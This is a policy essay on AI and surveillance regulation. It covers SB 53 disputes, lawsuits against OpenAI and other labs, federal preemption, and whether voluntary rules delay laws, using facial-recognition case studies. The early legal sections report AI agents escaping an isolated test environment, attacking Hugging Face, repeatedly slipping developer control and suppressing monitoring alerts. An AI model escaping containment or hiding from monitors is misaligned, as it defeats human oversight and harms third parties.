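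In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this category required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, the company had violated its framework and therefore SB 53.

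Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this reading wrong and was "confident in our compliance", but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one could not. No penalty appears to have followed.

The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue. If he had sued, a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI's own sentence meant. The Act does not require judges to interpret an unclear framework against the company that wrote it, so vague drafting gives a company some protection.

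### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Civil Code section 3494 lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The title page does not cite SB 53, but a claim of "unlawful" practices under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

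OpenAI's voluntary assurances are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

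*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta may have chosen the older laws for their remedies. SB 53 offers only a civil penalty when a company breaches its framework. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, and the older laws allow that. Under the Unfair Competition Law he can also seek restitution and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is small compared with SB 53's $1 million, but the total could grow quickly if the court counted violations by the number of people misled.

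SB 53's reporting duty also fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because legislators wrote the Act with mass casualties in mind and this first major loss of control caused a much smaller kind of harm. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The intruders reached five customer datasets, and nobody has reported injuries. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI admitted in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, which might qualify, but the company could dispute how much the risk had grown.

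Florida sued OpenAI before California did, claiming that ChatGPT endangers its users, especially children, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, relies on section 17200 alone.

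The nonprofits base much of their case on what the companies' leaders have said. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. In the week of the suit, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits argue that companies that say such things and cannot reliably control their systems should not be free to continue.

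These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the risks, but weaker evidence that building the models is unlawful or unfair, which the nonprofits have to prove. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing artificial general intelligence. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they themselves lost money or property.

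If public warnings become evidence, lawyers may advise executives to say less, just as fear of lawsuits could discourage deployers from making promises. Other laws limit how much a company can hold back. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and securities law requires a company that sells shares to disclose material risks to investors.

Another lawsuit makes nearly the opposite complaint. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The suit points to the weakness in Anthropic's reasoning about unilateral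 pauses. If a pause works only when competitors join it, the companies need an agreement, which antitrust law makes risky.

### Does federal law override the state laws?

As of early December 2026, Congress had repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws (preemption) but had not passed a general override. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025, according to the California Attorney General. Later that year, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

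President Trump then turned to an executive order, issued in December 2025. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it encourages federal agencies to attack laws like New York's in several ways, for example by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the government would still have to persuade a court.

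Two proposals from 2026 would replace state AI laws with federal ones. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under the Senate draft, companies would lose the right to set their own standard, which they have under SB 53.

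Neither draft had become law when the nonprofits sued. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, noted that Congress had not yet regulated AI but that this might change now that the Democrats had won control. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A department that wanted fewer safeguards could therefore try to write that into the contract.

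## Do self-imposed conditions delay or weaken the law that follows?

California's SB 53 makes large AI companies follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. If no company had published a framework, legislators might have set their own minimum standards or passed nothing. The same uncertainty applies to every statute that follows a voluntary rule. Economists have modeled how a voluntary rule can prevent a law, and several surveillance cases seem to fit the model, though other explanations often fit them as well.

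### How a voluntary rule can head off a law

Supporters of a new law have to organise, hire lawyers, persuade legislators and wait. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat this burden as a barrier that companies can exploit. If a company voluntarily gives people most of what a law would give them, supporters no longer find the law worth pursuing, and the company ends up with a weaker rule than it would otherwise have faced.

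Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose campaigners want a law on police facial recognition. On a scale from 0 to 10, the law would have a strictness of 8, and it would cost the public the equivalent of 3 to get it enacted. The law is therefore worth 5 to the public after costs. The police can respond with voluntary rules of various strengths:

| Voluntary rules | What the public has without a law | What it has with the law, after costs | Gain from enacting the law |
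|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strictness 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Strictness 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Strictness 5 on paper, 3 in practice | 3 | 5 | 2, if the public finds out |

If the police set their own rules at 5, the public has no reason to press for the law, because it ends up with 5 either way. The police face rules of 5 instead of 8, so they get the whole gain from avoiding a political fight. In the last row, the police follow only part of their rules. Campaigners who knew this would press for the law again. If they trust the published text, they won't campaign, and the public will be 2 worse off than it would have been with the law.

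In general, the voluntary rules have to be as strict as the law minus the difficulty of enacting it. If the law's strictness is 8 and the difficulty is 3, the police have to offer 5. A scandal that cut the difficulty to 1 would force them to offer 7. If the difficulty rose to 6, they would only have to offer 2. Above 8, nobody would pursue a law even if there were no rules at all, so the threat of legislation would give the police no reason to write any.

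In a study of American factories, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their toxic releases where conservation groups gained members, which the researchers took as a sign that regulation was more likely. They also set out conditions under which companies and consumers both gain from voluntary restraint, because neither has to pay for a political battle. Voluntary rules can therefore prevent a law without harming the public, but they do harm when they are weaker than they look.

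### What the model assumes

The model fits a factory better than a police force, because a company rarely removes cleaner equipment once it is installed, while a police force can quickly rewrite a policy. In the example, if the campaign group disbands and it would now cost 5 to start again, the police can lower their restraint from 5 to 3 without reviving the demand for a law. This is a reason to expect voluntary rules to weaken once public attention moves on.

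The model also assumes that people who want a law can see how strict the voluntary rules are and whether anyone follows them. Both are hard to see with a secret FBI procedure or a shop's watchlist. The model also treats the deployer and the legislature as separate. Governments often want the police to use a new technology, so ministers may prefer weak rules whether or not the police have written rules of their own.

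Voluntary restraint can also lead to a stricter law. Innes and Sam (2008) note that companies may cut pollution voluntarily to deter lobbying for tighter legal standards. They also mention the opposite motive, since a company that has already paid to cut its pollution may welcome a tighter standard that raises its rivals' costs. Microsoft's request for a facial recognition law, after it had adopted its own principles, looks like an example.

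### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a well-studied example of what can happen when nobody enforces voluntary rules. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, as public trust in the whole industry was falling. Its roughly 180 member companies all had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress without any required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

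In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the members had become cleaner:

1. They took the emissions of 246 chemicals that factories had reported to the federal government, and weighted each chemical by how toxic it was.
2. They predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far the real figure was above or below the prediction.
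3. They combined the factories of each company and compared yearly improvement between members and non-members.

Companies that were dirty for their type of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was not statistically significant in a further test that relied on companies joining or leaving, but few did, so the test was not very informative. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress that the programme had probably not caused.

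This supports the last row of the table, in which people get less than the published rules promise. It is weaker evidence that Responsible Care prevented a law, because Congress passed tough new limits on toxic air pollution in November 1990, a year after the launch.

The researchers could check the industry's promises only because a 1986 federal law made factories report their emissions. Police forces in England and American federal agents have no equivalent duty to report every face they scan. A chemical industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that a new management system had since replaced the scheme's codes and that a mandatory security programme now had outside verification. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, credits the research with helping to improve the scheme, and argues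 that effective schemes usually rely on outside checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. If so, voluntary rules work best while a law is still possible, and a government that praises them and rules out legislation may weaken them.

### Custody photographs

Police in England and Wales usually photograph the faces of people they arrest, and also take their fingerprints and DNA. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S and Marper* that keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had never been convicted violated Article 8. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which set time limits on keeping fingerprints and DNA but did not cover photographs. More than 1.7 million DNA profiles came off the national database.

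Less than eight weeks after the Act received royal assent, the High Court decided *RMC*, a case brought by a woman and a boy whom the police had arrested but never prosecuted. The Metropolitan Police had kept their photographs under a national code and guidance that treated unconvicted people much like convicted ones. The judges held this unlawful and gave the force a period "measured in months, not years" to revise its policy.

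The Home Office did not publish a review until 2017. It let people without a conviction ask the police to delete their photographs, and forces were normally expected to agree, but they did not have to delete anything until someone asked. Fraser Sampson, then the outgoing biometrics commissioner, estimated in an interview reported by Infosecurity Magazine that by 2023 the police still held "well over" three million images of people they had never charged. The police said the database could not delete images in bulk. Sampson answered that this "can't possibly be a defence because you built it". His successor, Tony Eastaugh, repeated the criticism and, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, warned that forces could still use the pictures for facial recognition. Images that should have been deleted years ago could therefore end up on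 a watchlist.

The contrast between DNA and photographs is good evidence of lock-in, and the nearest thing in this field to a controlled comparison. The same officers took both from the same people on the same day. A statute had expressly allowed the police to keep the DNA, so the government needed a new statute to comply with the ruling on DNA. Only a code and guidance governed how long the police kept the photographs, so the government could respond to *RMC* with more guidance, and did.

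Two other differences could explain part of the result. A Strasbourg judgment puts more pressure on ministers than one from the High Court, and DNA may worry people more than photographs do. The software also mattered, since a force that cannot delete records in bulk has a practical reason to resist any rule requiring bulk deletion. But a statutory deadline would have given the police a strong reason to fix the software.

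### The American code of 2016

In February 2012 the Obama White House published a privacy framework that asked the Commerce Department to organise codes of conduct for particular industries, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *NTIA Releases Facial Recognition Technology Best Practices* (2016). In December 2013 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) announced talks on the commercial use of facial recognition. Companies, trade associations and consumer groups were supposed to agree on the code.

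Nine consumer groups walked out of the NTIA talks on commercial facial recognition in 2015 because participants could not agree on a minimum standard for consent, according to National Law Review (2016). The remaining participants finished the code on 15 June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* calls its contents "general guidelines" and leaves each company to decide how to apply them, on the ground that detailed practices were not feasible for such different uses. Several of the groups that had left replied in Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the document gave individuals "no real protection". Alvaro Bedoya, a law professor who signed the statement, was a member of the Federal Trade Commission when it acted against Rite Aid in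 2023. Rite Aid had kept using its facial recognition cameras without telling customers for about four years after the code appeared.

Congress has still not passed a general law on commercial facial recognition, but there is little sign that the code caused the delay through lock-in. Congress has not passed a general consumer privacy law either, although the White House asked for one in the same 2012 framework. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), by Lyon, who also worked on the pre-emption model, offers a better explanation. It argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary schemes when political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. If that happened here, Congress would not have passed a law even without the code.

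State law supports this reading. The voluntary talks had collapsed over consent, but since 2008 Illinois has required companies to obtain informed consent before collecting face or fingerprint data, and the code did not displace that law. Campaigners later used the law to force a settlement on Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet.

### London's cameras

The Metropolitan Police went from ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019 to about 130 deployments in the eight months after its 2024 policy took effect. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) lists 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, roughly two thirds of all the arrests it had ever made with the technology. The BBC reported that the force then planned to increase its weekly deployments. Research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London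 Assembly, found that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with higher than average Black populations.

Growth counts as drift only if it breaks or loosens a condition, and no condition ever capped the number of deployments or the length of the list. By 2024, however, the force had dropped the rule, adopted during its last trials, that limited the "wanted" group to violent offences. This was drift, but it was open and lawful, because the force published the new wording and the High Court upheld it. The change also helps to explain how lists came to hold more than 16,000 faces.

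Fixed cameras removed an unwritten limit on deployments, which was the number of vans. Until October 2025 the force needed a van for a typical deployment, and it had only a few. The Croydon cameras needed no van, and staff monitored them remotely. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reports 24 operations and one arrest every 35 minutes. At that rate, the 173 arrests took about 100 hours of scanning, or just over four hours per operation. The average operation scanned nearly 20,000 people, slightly more than the van in Ilford had scanned in six hours.

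A lamppost camera therefore does much the same job as a van, somewhat faster, and can be used again the next day without a vehicle. Once the force has put up enough cameras, the main constraint will be the number of officers available to stop people.

The force called Croydon a pilot but kept the cameras afterwards as part of its regular deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* found that the force had not released its full evaluation when it published the results, so outsiders could not check its report of a single false alert. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) links the planned expansion into central London to both the pilot and the High Court's ruling.

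The written safeguards have largely survived the change. Computer Weekly reports that the cameras run only during deployments with officers present, and that the force draws up each watchlist less than 24 hours in advance and deletes it afterwards. The worry is that the force, which reviews its own policy every year, could drop the requirement for officers to be present without asking Parliament.

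London is nonetheless a poor example of lock-in, since ministers still intend to legislate. If the force's rules affected the bill, they more likely affected its strictness than its timing.

### Homeland Security's missing directive

In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Directive 026-11, which set limits on face recognition that no Act of Congress required. Officers could not use a match as their only reason for an enforcement action, and a trained person had to review possible matches first. The department also promised not to use the technology for indiscriminate or wide-scale monitoring, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

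The directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that a spokesperson called this routine maintenance that did "not represent a change in policy". But when staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, asked whether the directive still applied, the department would not say. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that the department had rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

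Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a photograph of their face. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times by early 2026. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, people cannot refuse the scan, and the department keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of American citizens and those that match nobody. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive determination" of immigration status that could outweigh a birth certificate.

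In November 2025, 25 civil society groups wrote to the department's chief privacy officer. In the letter, published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), they said they knew of no other American law enforcement agency that let officers treat a match as final. Even Customs and Border Protection, the sister agency that developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The groups asked the department to confirm whether the directive was still its policy.

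Either ICE's reported practice contradicts a directive that still applies, or the department dropped the directive without telling anyone. Both would be forms of drift. By contrast, when Attorneys General loosened the FBI's guidelines, they did so publicly.

The department's wider AI policy has also loosened. A revised version that took effect in September 2026 kept a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring, but it lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but this offers little protection where no law covers the technology.

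The directive probably did not stop Congress from legislating. In 2020, 2021 and early 2023, before the directive existed, members introduced bills to suspend federal use of facial recognition, and none passed. Supporters have now revived the idea in a broader bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorise each federal biometric system (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). If the directive hindered legislation, it did so by reassuring people outside Congress that agents already had firm rules.

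### The case for writing rules early

The main advantage of voluntary rules for the law that follows is that they give lawmakers something to learn from. Virginia's legislators could compare police forces that deleted number-plate records after a day with one that kept them for almost a year. The drafters of the British bill have the College of Policing's guidance, London's policy and the rules Immigration Enforcement published only weeks before ministers announced their plans. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the Immigration Enforcement rules include watchlist safeguards and accuracy thresholds. A legislature that acts before anyone has used a technology has to guess at such details.

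Written rules also produce evidence. Directive 026-11 required Homeland Security to report on its use of face recognition, and the resulting report covered performance reviews of eight major uses. It disclosed more on the subject than the department ever had before, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. In May 2025 the oversight board's staff found that the department's chief privacy officer had not done a review of airport face scans that the directive required, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). The staff could identify that failure only because the directive had put the duty in writing. Fussey and Murray similarly relied on the Metropolitan Police's own promises when they assessed its trials.

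A published policy also gives a court specific wording to rule against. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal identified the phrase that let officers put almost anyone on a watchlist, and other forces then had to write better rules. If South Wales Police had published nothing, Bridges would presumably still have won, but other forces would have learned much less from the judgment about what to fix. The drawback is that better rules can also help a force defend and expand its surveillance. The Metropolitan Police wrote a clearer policy, won its case and then announced more cameras.

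A weak code can even help the people who oppose it. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) reproduces a statement in which the groups that had left the 2016 talks said that the result "helps to make the case" for legislation. They may have been trying to make a defeat look better, since the federal legislation did not come.

Having no rules may well be worse than having voluntary ones, as Norfolk's unchecked number-plate searches suggest. In the numerical example, a law that costs 10 to enact will not be passed, so even a voluntary rule of strictness 2 is a gain. The case against voluntary rules is therefore strongest where a good law is achievable and weakest where the legislature is deadlocked. A good law was achievable for custody photographs in 2012, when Parliament had just legislated on DNA.

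Deployers could keep most of these advantages and reduce the danger by putting an end date on their rules or on the use of the technology. New Zealand's biometric code does something similar with its time-limited trials. If a police force had to stop using its cameras at the end of a trial unless Parliament approved them, it would have a reason to want a law.

### Why the cause is so hard to establish

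Proving that a voluntary rule delayed a law would require knowing when the law would have passed without it, which nobody can observe. When there is a voluntary rule and no statute, we cannot tell whether the rule prevented the statute or the legislature would not have acted anyway.

Comparing many places would not easily solve the problem. Police forces are likely to write careful rules where the public is already worried, and legislatures are more likely to act in those places too. A simple count might then suggest that voluntary rules lead to laws, even if each rule had delayed the law by several years. The bias is reversed where opponents have blocked legislation and officials have written a code as a second-best option, because the code then wrongly appears to have prevented the law.

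Official explanations are better evidence. But although Whitelaw cited the published safeguards on telephone tapping when he refused a statute, he also wanted to keep the courts out of secret operations, and he might have refused for that reason alone. Ministers can also cite existing rules to justify a decision they made for other reasons.

Close comparisons like the one between DNA and photographs help more, because they hold most of the circumstances constant. They are rare and each covers a single decision, but the British bill may soon provide another. If MPs propose requiring a judge to approve each facial recognition deployment, and ministers reply that the Metropolitan Police's existing safeguards already work, the record will contain direct evidence that a voluntary rule weakened the law. If ministers object only to the cost or the delay, the effect of the voluntary rules will be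 much harder to see.
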